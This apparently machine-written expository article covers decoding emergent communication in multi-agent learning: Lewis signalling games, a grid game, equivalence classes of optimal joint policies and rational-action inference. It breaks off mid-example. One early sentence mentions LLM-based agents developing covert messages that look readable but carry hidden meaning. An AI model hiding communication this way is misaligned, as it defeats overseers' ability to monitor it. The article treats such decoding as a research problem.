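# Why communication protocols are hard to decode: equivalence classes of communicative and environment-level strategies

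## A team's messages seen from outside

A communication protocol is a shared practice by which the members of a team send messages and act on those they receive. In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn to act together, protocols often arise without a designer. The agents start with meaningless symbols, which acquire meaning from how the agents use them. An observer can record every message and action and still not know what the messages mean, because an agent usually sends a message in response to something only it saw.

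Cope and McBurney (2025) formalized this problem in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*. They start with an infant listening to adults talk. The infant hears the sounds but sees only part of what is going on, and the adults may be talking about something out of its sight. Work on machine language learning typically assumes that the learner sees everything relevant, and Cope and McBurney drop that assumption. They also mention that the same methods may be needed to decode covert signals between agents built on large language models, which can develop text that looks readable but secretly carries another meaning.

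The speaker is the agent that sends a message, the listener is the agent that acts on it, and the observer is an outsider who tries to work out what the messages mean.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the smallest version of the problem in his book *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain how words could have conventional meanings when nobody had a language in which to agree on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), Lewis took a convention to be an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is one example. Driving on the left would work as well, but nobody has a reason to switch alone.

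Signals can work the same way. In Lewis's example, retold in NetLogo's *Signaling Game*, Paul Revere and the custodian of a Boston church agreed on a code during the American Revolution. The custodian would hang two lanterns in the steeple if the British came by sea, one if they came by land, and none if they were not coming. The warning would have worked just as well if the two men had swapped the meanings of one lantern and two.

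Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, sets out the rules of the general game. Nature picks a state of the world. The speaker sees the state and sends a signal. The listener sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act; both players receive 1 if the listener chooses it and 0 otherwise. (Lewis's own names for the players, as *Communication and Representation* (2020) notes, were "communicator" and "audience".)

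With two states, two signals and two acts, the speaker has four possible rules and so does the listener, which makes sixteen pairs. If the two states are equally likely, the average payoffs are these:

| Speaker's rule | Listener: signal 1 → act 1, signal 2 → act 2 | Listener: signal 1 → act 2, signal 2 → act 1 | Listener: always act 1 | Listener: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → signal 1, state 2 → signal 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
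| State 1 → signal 2, state 2 → signal 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs earn the full payoff of 1. Lewis called such a pair a signalling system. Signal 1 goes with state 1 in one system and with state 2 in the other. Swapping the signals turns one system into the other, and nothing in the rules of the game favours either. The number of systems grows quickly with the size of the game because any reordering of the signals gives another equally good system. There are six systems with three states and twenty-four with four.

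The table also contains pairs that are stable but not good, so two players who have settled into a habit may not have found the best one. If the speaker always sends signal 1 and the listener always chooses act 1, neither can gain by changing alone, but they earn only ½. Skyrms calls this a pooling equilibrium.

### The grid game

Lewis's game ends after one signal and one act. Cope and McBurney use a slightly richer game, which will serve as the running example. The board is a square grid with one goal cell. The speaker sees only the goal, and all it can do is send a message. The listener sees its own cell and the speaker's message, but not the goal. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves it where it was. The team loses 1 point for each step and gains 1 point when the listener reaches the goal, which ends the episode.

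The bonus is the same for every route, so the team can improve only the number of steps. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses the same device for two robots that have to find each other on a grid. A small penalty on every action means that the robots earn the most reward by meeting as soon as possible. In the grid game, a team plays perfectly if the listener always takes a shortest route to the goal, and there are often several such routes.

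How much the speaker can tell the listener depends on how many messages it has. Cope and McBurney introduce the game with four-bit messages, of which there are sixteen. Their first worked example fits a four-by-four board, so every cell could have its own message. Later they use a five-by-five board and suppose the speaker has 30 messages for its 25 possible goals. With only sixteen messages on this larger board, at least two goals would have to share a message.

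### The formal model

The grid game is an instance of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a cooperating team whose members each see only part of the situation. "Decentralised" means that every agent chooses its own actions. "Partially observable" means that an agent's observations need not reveal the whole state of the world. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the present actions, however the team got there. Cope and McBurney write the model as a tuple

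$$M = (S, A, T, r, \Omega, O)$$

and, to let the agents communicate, they split the actions $A_i$ of each agent $i$ into environment actions $A_i^e$ and message actions $A_i^c$, so that $A_i = A_i^e \times A_i^c$. At every step an agent can then both act in the world and send a message.

| Symbol | In general | In the grid game |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states of the world | every combination of a goal cell and a cell for the listener |
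| $A_i^e$ | the environment actions of agent $i$ | four moves for the listener, none for the speaker |
| $A_i^c$ | the message actions of agent $i$ | the speaker's stock of messages |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions | the listener moves one cell, or stays put at an edge |
| $r$ | a single reward that the whole team shares | −1 for a step, +1 for arrival |
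| $\Omega_i$ | the things that agent $i$ can observe | the goal for the speaker; its own cell and the message for the listener |
| $O$ | the rule that gives each agent its observation of a state | the speaker learns the goal, the listener its own cell |

The set of all messages is $\Sigma$. $T$ depends on the environment actions alone, so a message cannot push the listener towards the goal or open a door. It can change the world only by changing what some other agent decides to do, so it has no meaning until the agents' own rules give it one. Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, impose the same restriction and reach the same conclusion. They define no language in advance, and a message gets its meaning from the policy of the agent that sends it. They also specify that a message becomes part of what the recipient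 observes, which the tuple above leaves implicit.

Some versions of the model penalize communication. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) adds a penalty for each message sent but none for silence, so the agents have to decide when a message is worth the penalty. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) still uses that version. The grid game has no penalty for messages.

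A policy is an agent's complete rule of behaviour. It takes the observations that the agent has made so far and returns an action, or a probability for each action. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) writes the rule for environment actions as $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_{-i})$, the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ given its own history $\tau_i$ and the messages $m_{-i}$ from everybody else. An agent that also talks needs a rule for choosing messages. For the speaker in the grid game this is a function

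$$\pi^c : \Omega_{\text{speaker}} \to \Sigma$$

from what it observes to the message it sends. This function is the speaker's code.

The policies of all the agents together, for messages and for actions, form a joint policy $\pi$. Its value is the total reward that the team can expect when it follows $\pi$,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where the average runs over starting positions and over any chance in the world or in the policies. A joint policy is optimal if no other joint policy has a higher value. The set of all optimal ones is

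$$\Pi^* = \{\pi \in \Pi : V(\pi) \geq V(\pi') \text{ for every } \pi' \in \Pi\}.$$

Optimality is a property of the whole team, so it makes little sense to ask whether a code is optimal by itself. In the payoff table for Lewis's game, for example, the speaker's rule in the top row has a payoff of 1 with one listener and 0 with another.

### What the observer has to go on

The observer knows the model $M$, which for the grid game means the size of the board, the effect of each move, the reward, and what kind of thing each agent can see. The observer does not know which joint policy the team follows. It also takes no part in the game, so it cannot send a message to find out how the listener would react.

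The observer has a record of past play. Each entry in Cope and McBurney's data holds the message $m_t$, the speaker's action $a_t^s$, the listener's action $a_t^r$ and any public information $g_t$, which everyone can see. The entries omit the two private observations, $o_t^s$ and $o_t^r$. Their grid game has no public information and the speaker never moves, so the record of an episode is just one message and a list of the listener's moves. For example, the observer might see that the speaker sent "0011" and the listener then went right, right and up.

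The observer sees neither the goal nor the cell where the listener started. A five-by-five board has 600 combinations of start and goal, excluding those where the listener starts on the goal, and any of them is possible in a given episode until the moves rule some out. A record of the rewards would not help, because the number of moves already determines them.

The rules determine the set $\Pi^*$, but an observer still has to compute it, and Goldman and Zilberstein point out that finding even one optimal joint policy for a general Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. Such problems are believed to take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The grid game is small enough that this doesn't matter.

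### Equivalence classes

An observer can organize a large set of possible policies by grouping those that are alike in some chosen respect. The mathematical tool for this is an equivalence relation, such as "was born in the same month as". This relation is reflexive, because everyone was born in the same month as themselves. It is symmetric, because if Ann was born in the same month as Ben, then Ben was born in the same month as Ann. It is also transitive, because if Ben also shares his birth month with Carla, then so does Ann. Any relation with these three properties puts each member of a population in exactly one group, here the group for their birth month. The groups are called equivalence classes, and $[x]$ denotes the class that contains $x$. "Lives within a mile of" is not an equivalence relation because it is not transitive. Ann may live within a mile of Ben, and Ben within a mile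 of Carla, while Ann and Carla live nearly two miles apart.

The relation "was born on the same day of the same month as" divides the same population more finely. It splits each of the twelve classes into smaller ones, and people born in different months remain in different classes.

The sixteen pairs of speaker and listener policies in Lewis's game fall into four classes if we treat pairs as equivalent when they lead to the same act in every state. Two pairs always choose the correct act, two always choose the wrong one, six always choose act 1 and six always choose act 2. The two that always choose correctly are the signalling systems, which use the signals in opposite ways. Cope and McBurney sort a team's joint policies with two equivalence relations. One compares what the team does in the world, and the other, which is finer, also compares how it signals.

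### What it means to decode

To decode a team's messages is to recover the speaker's code $\pi^c$, and through it the observations that the speaker kept to itself. Once the observer has the code it can read a message $m$ backwards, as the set of observations that would have led the speaker to send it:

$$\{o \in \Omega_{\text{speaker}} : \pi^c(o) = m\}.$$

If each goal has its own message, the observer learns exactly which goal cell the speaker saw. If several goals share a message, the observer learns only that the goal was one of them, but the listener learns no more than that from the message either. The speaker never sees the listener's starting cell, so no message can convey it, and the observer can only infer it from the moves, if at all.

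In Lewis's game, a record of the signals and acts is not enough to determine what the signals mean. Suppose an observer who never sees the states finds that act 2 always follows signal 1 and act 1 always follows signal 2. The players may be using the signalling system in which signal 1 stands for state 2. But the speaker may equally be sending signal 1 in state 1, to a listener who gets every signal wrong. If the states are equally likely, both cases produce the same record, with the same frequencies, even though signal 1 means opposite things in them. The first pair of players scores 1 every time and the second always scores 0, so an observer who assumes that the players do as well as the game allows can rule out the second case. Cope and McBurney make that assumption about the team in the grid game, and decode its messages by ruling out every goal for which the listener's moves would not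 have been optimal.

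## How optimal teams can differ in what they do and in how they signal

An observer who assumes that a team plays optimally can discard every joint policy outside $\Pi^*$, but usually many remain. In the grid game, one listener may go up and then right while another goes right and then up, and both arrive in the same number of steps. Two teams may also make the same moves but use different messages to coordinate them. Cope and McBurney describe decoding as finding which optimal joint policy the team follows, and they sort the candidates by these two kinds of difference.

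### Teams that make the same moves

Under Cope and McBurney's Definition 1, two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are environment-level strategically equivalent if they respond alike to everything the team might observe:

$$\pi'(\mathbf{o}) = \pi(\mathbf{o}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{o} \in \Omega.$$

The symbol for this relation is $\stackrel{e}{\equiv}$. A joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ lists what each agent observes at one moment. In the grid game, it consists of the goal $g$, which the speaker sees, and the cell $x$, which the listener sees.

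The equation has to compare environment actions only, even though a joint policy returns both messages and environment actions. Cope and McBurney go on to say that joint policies in the same class can have different communication policies. If the equation compared messages too, equivalent teams would have to send the same messages and take the same actions in every situation, so they would have the same joint policy and every class would have only one member.

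A similar problem arises on the left of the arrow, in what the agents observe, because the listener observes the message too. Suppose one team uses "0011" for the top left cell and "1100" for the bottom right cell, and another team swaps the two messages. Their listeners react to "0011" in opposite ways, yet for any given goal they walk the same route. To put these teams in one class, we must restrict $\mathbf{o}$ to what the agents see of the world and compare the teams after the message has been delivered. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, use this order in their model. They divide every step into a phase before communication, when the agents choose their messages, and a phase after it, when the agents know what the others have sent and choose their environment actions.

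In the grid game, the speaker's code turns the goal into a message $\pi^c(g)$, and the listener's rule $\pi^e$ turns its cell and that message into a move. Together they give

$$E_\pi(g, x) = \pi^e\big(x,\ \pi^c(g)\big).$$

The function $E_\pi$ is the team's environment-level strategy. It runs from what the team observes to what the team does, and the message has dropped out along the way. Two joint policies are equivalent under Definition 1 when they have the same $E_\pi$. (For agents that remember what they saw earlier, $\mathbf{o}$ has to be the whole history of observations.)

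Definition 2 gathers all the joint policies that share a strategy into an environment-level class,

$$[\pi]^e = \{\pi' \in \Pi : \pi' \stackrel{e}{\equiv} \pi\},$$

and Definition 3 picks out the classes that contain an optimal joint policy:

$$\text{Optimal-Strategies}(M) = \{[\pi]^e : \pi \in \Pi^*\}.$$

Two optimal classes may reach the same outcome by different means, like the two listeners who take different routes. Cope and McBurney add that such classes may reach different outcomes of equal value. If the board had two goal cells with the same reward at the same distance, one team might always go to the left one and another to the right one. *Who Needs to Know?* (2023) uses "strategic equivalence" in a different sense, to group a partner's policies by the best responses to them.

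### The theorem, and why it needs free messages

Cope and McBurney's theorem is that the optimal joint policies are the union of the optimal environment-level classes:

$$\Pi^* = \bigcup_{C \,\in\, \text{Optimal-Strategies}(M)} C.$$

If one member of a class is optimal, so is every other member, no matter how it signals.

Half of the proof is immediate. Every optimal joint policy belongs to its own class, which is optimal by Definition 3, so the union contains all of $\Pi^*$.

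The other half of the proof must show that the union contains only optimal policies. Suppose $\pi$ is an optimal joint policy, $\pi'$ is in the same class, and both teams start in the same state. They make the same observations, so they take the same environment actions. The transition rule $T$ depends only on environment actions, so the next state has the same probabilities for both teams, and so do their next observations. Repeating this argument until the episode ends shows that both teams pass through the same states and take the same environment actions with the same probabilities. If the reward depends only on those states and actions, then $V(\pi') = V(\pi)$, so $\pi'$ is also optimal.

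Sending messages can reduce a team's reward. Cope and McBurney define the reward as a function of the joint action, which formally includes the messages, so their definition allows a penalty for sending them. Their grid game has no such penalty. Pynadath and Tambe write the reward as the sum of one part for actions in the world and another for messages, and call communication free when the message part is always zero. They concede that real settings are rarely like this, though some come close.

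The theorem fails even in Lewis's game if sending a message reduces the team's payoff. Suppose the speaker can send signal 1, send signal 2 or stay silent, and each signal reduces the payoff by 0.1. One team uses signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2. Its listener always chooses the correct act, so the team earns 0.9. A second team stays silent in state 1 and uses signal 2 for state 2. Its listener also always chooses correctly, but its speaker signals in only half of the rounds, so the team earns 0.95 on average. No team can do better, because a speaker that distinguishes the two states has to signal in at least one of them, and a team that cannot distinguish them earns at most ½. Both teams have the same environment-level strategy, but only the second is optimal.

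Even swapping two labels can matter when sending one carries a larger penalty than sending the other. Paul Revere's friend in the steeple hung no lanterns when the British were not coming. If the two men had used two lanterns for "not coming" and none for "by sea", the code would have been just as clear, but his friend would have had to burn two lanterns every quiet night. The theorem would still hold if every episode carried the same penalty, whatever the speaker sent and even if it sent nothing, because that would lower every team's total by the same amount.

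### Teams that group situations in the same way

In a team without communication, agents that act alike in every situation have the same policy. When agents can send messages, two teams can share an environment-level strategy and still use different codes.

Some of these differences are trivial. If a team exchanges "0011" and "1100" everywhere, in the speaker's code and in the listener's replies, nothing about the team has changed except the labels. Definition 4 sets such differences aside. Two joint policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are communication-level strategically equivalent, written $\pi_A \stackrel{c}{\equiv} \pi_B$, if they are environment-level equivalent and, for each agent $i$, there is a bijection $\phi_i$ with

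$$\pi^c_{A,i}(o_i) = \phi_i\big(\pi^c_{B,i}(o_i)\big) \quad \text{for all } o_i \in \Omega_i.$$

A bijection is a one-to-one pairing that leaves nothing out on either side. Here it pairs the messages one code uses with the messages the other uses. Cope and McBurney write $\phi_i$ as a map from the agent's whole stock of messages to itself, but describe it as a bijection between the messages in use. The difference doesn't matter for a finite stock, because two codes that use the same number of messages also leave the same number unused, and the unused messages can be paired in any way.

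Definition 5 forms the communication-level class

$$[\pi]^c = \{\pi' \in \Pi : \pi' \stackrel{c}{\equiv} \pi\}.$$

Definition 4 applies only to joint policies that already share a strategy, so each communication-level class lies inside a single environment-level class.

There is a simpler way to describe what a relabelling preserves. Any code divides the speaker's possible observations into groups, one group for each message it uses. This division is the code's partition. *Two codes differ only by a relabelling if and only if they have the same partition.*

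To see why, suppose first that $\phi$ turns code $B$ into code $A$. Since $\phi$ is one-to-one, two goals share a message in code $A$ exactly when they share one in code $B$, so the groups are the same. Conversely, suppose the groups are the same. Then we can pair each message of code $B$ with the message that code $A$ uses for the same group. Each group has one message in each code, and different groups have different messages, so this pairing is a bijection that turns code $B$ into code $A$.

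In a game with one speaker, an environment-level strategy and a partition together determine a communication-level class. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) relies on a similar result for games of many steps, where the relabelling can also change with what all the agents already know.

Some strategies cannot be combined with some partitions. If two goals share a message, the listener must make the same move for both from every cell in which either could still be the goal. A strategy that requires different moves there needs a finer partition. The finest partition, in which every goal has its own message, works with every strategy. Pynadath and Tambe prove a general version of this for free communication. Given any team, they construct a second one whose members report everything they observe and act exactly as the first team does. Each agent in the second team uses the full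 reports to work out what its counterpart would have known, then does what the counterpart would have done.

### "Go up" and "Go to tile 9"

Cope and McBurney illustrate both kinds of difference with two speakers on a five-by-five board, who can each choose from 30 utterances. One uses four utterances, one for each direction, such as "Go up!", while the other uses 25, one for each possible goal, such as "Go to tile 9!" No bijection exists between four utterances and 25, so the two codes are not equivalent.

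The speakers also differ in how much choice they leave the listener. Cope and McBurney draw two shortest routes between the same start and goal, one green and one orange. A listener who hears "Go to tile 9!" may take either route, but "Go up!" fits only the orange one.

However, the direction code does not fit the game as Cope and McBurney first set it up. A speaker that sees only the goal cannot know whether the listener should go up, since the same goal may be above one starting cell and below another. The speaker would also have to see the listener's cell and send a new message at each step, because the right direction changes along the way. The formal model allows an agent to send a message at every step, but the rule $O$, which determines what each agent sees, would have to change. In their conclusion, Cope and McBurney describe the grid game as one in which a single message settles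 each episode and the two agents observe nothing in common.

The example works in the modified game. The speaker observes one of 600 combinations of a goal cell and a different listener cell. The tile code sorts these into 25 groups of 24, one for each goal, while the direction code sorts them into four groups by the next move. The direction code also fully determines the listener's strategy. When the goal is directly above the listener, the speaker must say "up" and the listener must move up. This can happen in any cell that has a neighbour above it, so a listener in such a cell must always respond to "up" by moving up. The same holds for the other three directions.

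These two codes use different numbers of messages, so they are not equivalent. Codes with the same number of messages can also fail to be equivalent, because they can group the goals differently. This happens even on the smallest board.

### When two goals can share a message

In the original game, the speaker sees only the goal, and the episode ends as soon as the listener reaches it. A team can therefore play perfectly without a separate message for every goal, because two neighbouring goals can share a message without adding any steps.

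Number the cells of a two-by-two board 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Suppose the speaker sends one message for both goal 1 and goal 2, and the listener keeps that message in mind until the episode ends. The moves that lie on a shortest route are these:

| Listener's cell | Goal is 1 | Goal is 2 | Move that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | already over | right | right |
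| 2 | left | already over | left |
| 3 | up | up or right | up |
| 4 | up or left | up | up |

Every row has a move that suits both goals. From cell 3, the listener goes up to cell 1. If the goal is 1, the episode ends there. If the episode continues, the goal must be 2, so the listener goes right and reaches cell 2 in two steps, the fewest possible from cell 3.

The same strategy works for any two neighbouring goals on a board of any size, because one is always exactly one step nearer to the listener. The listener goes to the nearer goal first and, if nothing happens, takes one more step to the other.

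A team cannot use the same message for two goals that are not neighbours without losing performance. Call the goals $g$ and $h$, and suppose the listener starts one step from $g$ on a shortest route to $h$. Moving to $g$ is the only good move if the goal is $g$, but it leads away from $h$. Because the listener receives the same message for both goals, it will waste time on one of them.

Three goals can never share a message, because all three would have to be neighbours of one another, which is impossible on a square grid. A partition therefore loses nothing if each group contains one goal or two neighbouring goals. A set of neighbouring pairs in which no cell appears more than once is called a matching of the grid, and it corresponds to covering the grid with dominoes and single squares.

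### Every optimal team on a two-by-two board

Cope and McBurney do not count the classes in their game, but a two-by-two board is small enough to count them by hand. The count below assumes that agents never choose at random and that the listener acts only on its current cell and the message. It also assumes that every combination of a goal and a different starting cell can occur.

There are twelve such combinations. In eight, the listener starts next to the goal and has one good move. In the other four, it starts diagonally opposite the goal and can go either way round. If all twelve are equally likely, a perfect team needs 4/3 steps on average, and the value of its joint policy is $1 - 4/3 = -1/3$.

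The listener has a choice of route only on the four diagonal trips. Each has two routes, so there are $2^4 = 16$ optimal environment-level strategies, and therefore 16 optimal environment-level classes.

The board has seven matchings, which give seven partitions without loss. In one, each goal has its own message, and all 16 strategies are possible. In four, a single pair of neighbours shares a message. The table above shows how such a pair restricts the strategy. When goals 1 and 2 share a message, the listener must go up from cells 3 and 4, which fixes the route for two of the four diagonal trips. The trips to goals 3 and 4 can still take either route, so four strategies are left. In the last two partitions, the goals form two pairs, either the two rows or the two columns, which fixes all four trips and leaves one strategy.

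Each combination of a partition and a strategy that fits it is one communication-level class. With four labels available, the full count is:

| Partition | How many | Strategies for each | Classes | Ways to label each | Optimal joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four single goals | 1 | 16 | 16 | 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 | 384 |
| One pair, two single goals | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | 384 |
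| Two pairs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 24 |
| Total | 7 | | 34 | | 792 |

The total of 792 counts the listener's replies only in situations that can occur during play. A complete rule for the listener must also specify a reply to messages that the speaker never sends, and a move for cells where the episode would already have ended. Filling in these unused entries in every possible way doesn't change what either agent does, but it raises the number of optimal joint policies to 3,244,032, out of about 1.1 trillion joint policies.

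The same 34 classes look rather different when sorted by strategy. On each diagonal trip the listener enters the goal through one of the goal's two neighbours. Two neighbouring goals can share a message if the listener enters each of them through the other. How much freedom the speaker has thus depends on the habits of the listener:

| Route on diagonal trips | Strategies | Classes in each | Optimal joint policies in each |
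|---|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise, or always anticlockwise | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Always vertical first, or always horizontal first | 2 | 4 | 84 |
| Any other mixture | 12 | 2 | 48 |

A listener that always goes clockwise passes through cell 2 on its way to goal 4, but through cell 1 on its way to goal 2. No two goals are each on the way to the other, so the speaker needs a separate message for each goal. A listener that always makes its vertical move first passes through cell 2 on its way to goal 1 and through cell 1 on its way to goal 2, and the same holds for goals 3 and 4. Its speaker can name the exact cell, use one message for both goals in either row and name the exact cell in the other, or say only "top" or "bottom".

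These four codes lead to the same moves, so someone who knew the listener's move for every goal and cell still couldn't tell which code the speaker was using. The difference matters for interpreting the messages, because one code always identifies the exact goal and another identifies only its row.

When messages are free, the team gains nothing by choosing the shorter code. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that this changes when some messages cost more than others. Agents that see both coordinates of a location may do better to send only one, if that costs less and is just as useful. The code that uses only "top" and "bottom" is a minimal example.

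The number of labels affects the count in two ways:

| Labels available | Communication-level classes | Optimal joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 108 |
| 4 | 34 | 792 |
| 5 | 34 | 2,920 |

Each additional label, up to the fourth, lets the team divide the goals into more groups, which adds classes. A fifth label adds no classes because there are only four goals to tell apart, but it gives the team more ways to name the same groups.

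A team needs at least two messages to play perfectly, and teams that use exactly two still fall into two classes. In one class, the speaker names the row and the listener moves vertically first. In the other, the speaker names the column and the listener moves horizontally first. Both earn $-1/3$, and no relabelling turns one into the other. Chauhan and Bera note more generally that distinct codes can all be optimal when a team has enough messages to do as well as it could with an unlimited supply, and here two are enough.

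### Larger boards

As the board grows, there are soon too many strategies to list. On a five-by-five board, each goal has 16 cells that lie in neither its row nor its column, and from each of these the listener has two good moves. That makes $25 \times 16 = 400$ independent choices. A one-to-one code alone therefore allows $2^{400}$ environment-level strategies, a number with 121 digits.

Twelve pairs of neighbouring squares and one single square cover the board, so 13 messages are enough for perfect play. This is the minimum, because no message can stand for more than two goals. A four-bit code provides 16 messages, which suffice if at least nine pairs of neighbouring goals each share a message. The four-by-four board, on which Cope and McBurney first show how an observer might narrow down the goal, needs only eight messages, so the speaker could use three bits.

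Sharing messages restricts the listener much less here than on the small board. Two goals with separate messages give the listener a choice of moves in 32 situations. If two neighbouring goals in the same row share a message, the listener has a choice only in the 12 cells outside that row and their two columns, so each shared pair removes 20 of the 400 choices. With 12 pairs, 160 choices are left, and even a code with only 13 messages is compatible with $2^{160}$ strategies.

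*Number of monomer-dimer tilings of n X n chessboard*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives the number of partitions, counted as the ways to cover a square board with dominoes and single squares. There are 7 for a two-by-two board (matching the count above), 10,012 for four-by-four and 2,810,694 for five-by-five. A speaker with 30 labels can use any of the 2,810,694 partitions of the five-by-five board.

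All but one of these partitions have at least one shared message, but only about one communication-level class in 26,000 does, because each pair of goals that shares a message divides the number of possible strategies by $2^{20}$, or about a million. An observer who knows only that a team is optimal can't tell whether to treat all partitions or all classes as equally likely. The first assumption would make them almost certain that some goals share a message, and the second would make them almost certain that none do.

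## The case that rational behaviour reveals what messages mean

A five-by-five board allows at least $2^{400}$ optimal strategies, so an observer is very unlikely to identify the team's exact strategy from a few episodes. But these strategies differ only in the order of the listener's moves. A listener that starts three columns to the left of the goal and one row below it will make three moves right and one move up, in one of four orders. An observer can therefore work out where the listener was going by counting its moves in each direction, whatever their order.

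The case for decoding starts from the fact that the listener reaches the goal in every episode without a wasted step, even though it cannot see the goal. Luck can't explain this over many episodes, because a listener with no information about the goal would often set off in the wrong direction. The message is the listener's only input that depends on the goal, so the information must come from the message. The speaker sees only the goal, so its messages can't be about anything else. An observer who works out where the listener was heading after each "0011" has therefore worked out what "0011" means.

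### The intentional stance

Cope and McBurney relate their assumption of rationality to the "intentional stance", a way of predicting behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated with a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* (1971). The best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for their designers to predict from the code, but an opponent could anticipate a program's moves by assuming it was well designed for winning and working out which move would be best.

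Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor first works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The predictor then expects the agent to do whatever furthers its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Someone decoding messages runs these steps backwards, from what the agent did to what it must have known. This is usually hard because an action is evidence of a belief only to someone who knows the desire behind it. A man who walks past a bakery may think it is closed, or he may not be hungry. Dennett accepts that we have to ascribe beliefs and desires together. He imagines explorers on a distant planet who interpret its inhabitants by first working out what such creatures would need to survive. The observer of the grid game has an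 easier task because it already knows the reward, and therefore what the team wants, so it only has to infer the agents' information.

The stance can be useful even when it does not single out one action. Dennett notes that a chess player in a typical position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. In the grid game, a listener that knows the goal has one or two good moves out of four.

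Dennett also gives a reason to expect more evidence to narrow down the meaning. A thermostat has so few connections to the world that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its internal states to temperature. If an engineer gives it other ways to sense the cold, some knowledge of geography, and the job of choosing and buying the fuel, each addition leaves fewer interpretations that fit everything the device does, until a single one is "practically (but never in principle)" dictated. Dennett concedes that two rival interpretations may work about equally well, but he considers this negligible in practice for human beings, the most complex case we know.

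Each new episode in which a message is used connects it to the world in one more way, and a proposed meaning has to fit all of these connections. But the listener in the grid game is much more like the thermostat than like a human being, so whether its connections are rich enough to settle what the messages mean depends on the details of the game.

### What infants expect

Cope and McBurney also draw on studies of infants, who face the decoding problem themselves. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations (1998)* describes an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it took the straight path, even though the straight path was new to them. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign that an event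 was unexpected.

*Teleological reasoning in infancy (2003)*, which Cope and McBurney cite, explains such results by a "principle of rational action", according to which one-year-olds assume that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. On this account, infants relate an action to a goal and to the physical obstacles in the way. Unlike someone taking Dennett's stance, they do not yet attribute beliefs or desires to anyone. An observer of the grid game can find the goal by the same reasoning, and has to consider what the agents know only when linking the goal to the message.

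The assumption extends to teams. In *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, Mascaro and Csibra (2022) showed 14-month-olds an animation in which one agent pushed a ball through a gap in a wall and another carried it to its destination. In the critical test, each agent took the shortest path for its own part of the job, but the pair could have travelled less in total by using another gap. Infants looked longer at this than at the same movements in a setting with no shorter alternative. Only 16 infants were in that condition, and a companion study with younger infants was inconclusive. Mascaro and Csibra add that an expectation of efficiency helps to assess hypotheses about a goal but does not produce them. Likewise, the observer in the grid game has to begin decoding with a list of possible goals.

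Cope and McBurney single out *Twelve-month-old infants recognize that speech can communicate unobservable intentions* (Vouloumanos, Onishi and Pogue, 2012), in which infants watched a woman try to stack a ring on a funnel that she couldn't reach. A second person, who had not seen these attempts, then joined her. The woman turned to this person and either said "koba", a made-up word, or coughed. After "koba", infants looked longer if the second person did anything other than stack the ring as the woman had intended. After a cough, they looked equally long at every outcome. They also didn't expect the second person to stack the ring when a man had made the failed attempts and the woman then said "koba", so they seem to have understood the word as conveying the speaker's own intention.

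These infants knew what the woman wanted before they heard the word. The experiment shows that they expect speech to carry private information to a listener, which the decoding argument assumes, but not that they can recover that information from what the listener does.

Another line of evidence, from infant imitation, has weakened. Cope and McBurney cite a 2002 study of "rational imitation" by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in which infants were more likely to copy an odd action, touching an object with the head, if the demonstrator's hands had been free. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft reports a later experiment that gave infants five minutes to get used to seeing a demonstrator wrapped in a blanket. About 70 per cent of them then copied the head touch, whether or not the demonstrator's hands were free. The researchers concluded that rational thinking does not explain what infants choose to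 copy at this age. That conclusion is about the infants' own imitation, so it does not undermine the looking-time results about what they expect of others.

### Elimination

Cope and McBurney turn the assumption of rationality into a procedure with three steps:

1. For each recorded episode, go through every cell in which the listener could have started.
2. If some optimal policy would make the recorded moves from that cell, work out where the goal would have to be, and add it to the episode's set of possible goals.
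3. Take the intersection of these sets, which contains the goals that fit every episode.

The intersection has to run over episodes with the same message, since a different message may refer to a different goal. If $G(a)$ is the set of goals that fit a list of moves $a$, the goals that remain for a message $m$ are

$$G(m) = \bigcap_{k \,:\, m_k = m} G(a_k),$$

where $m_k$ and $a_k$ are the message and the moves of episode $k$.

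Each cell of a four-by-four board is written as (column, row), with rows numbered from the bottom. The observer does not see where the listener starts, but each recorded episode runs until the listener arrives. Suppose the speaker sends "0011" in three episodes, and the listener moves "right, right, up" in the first, "left, down" in the second and "up, up" in the third.

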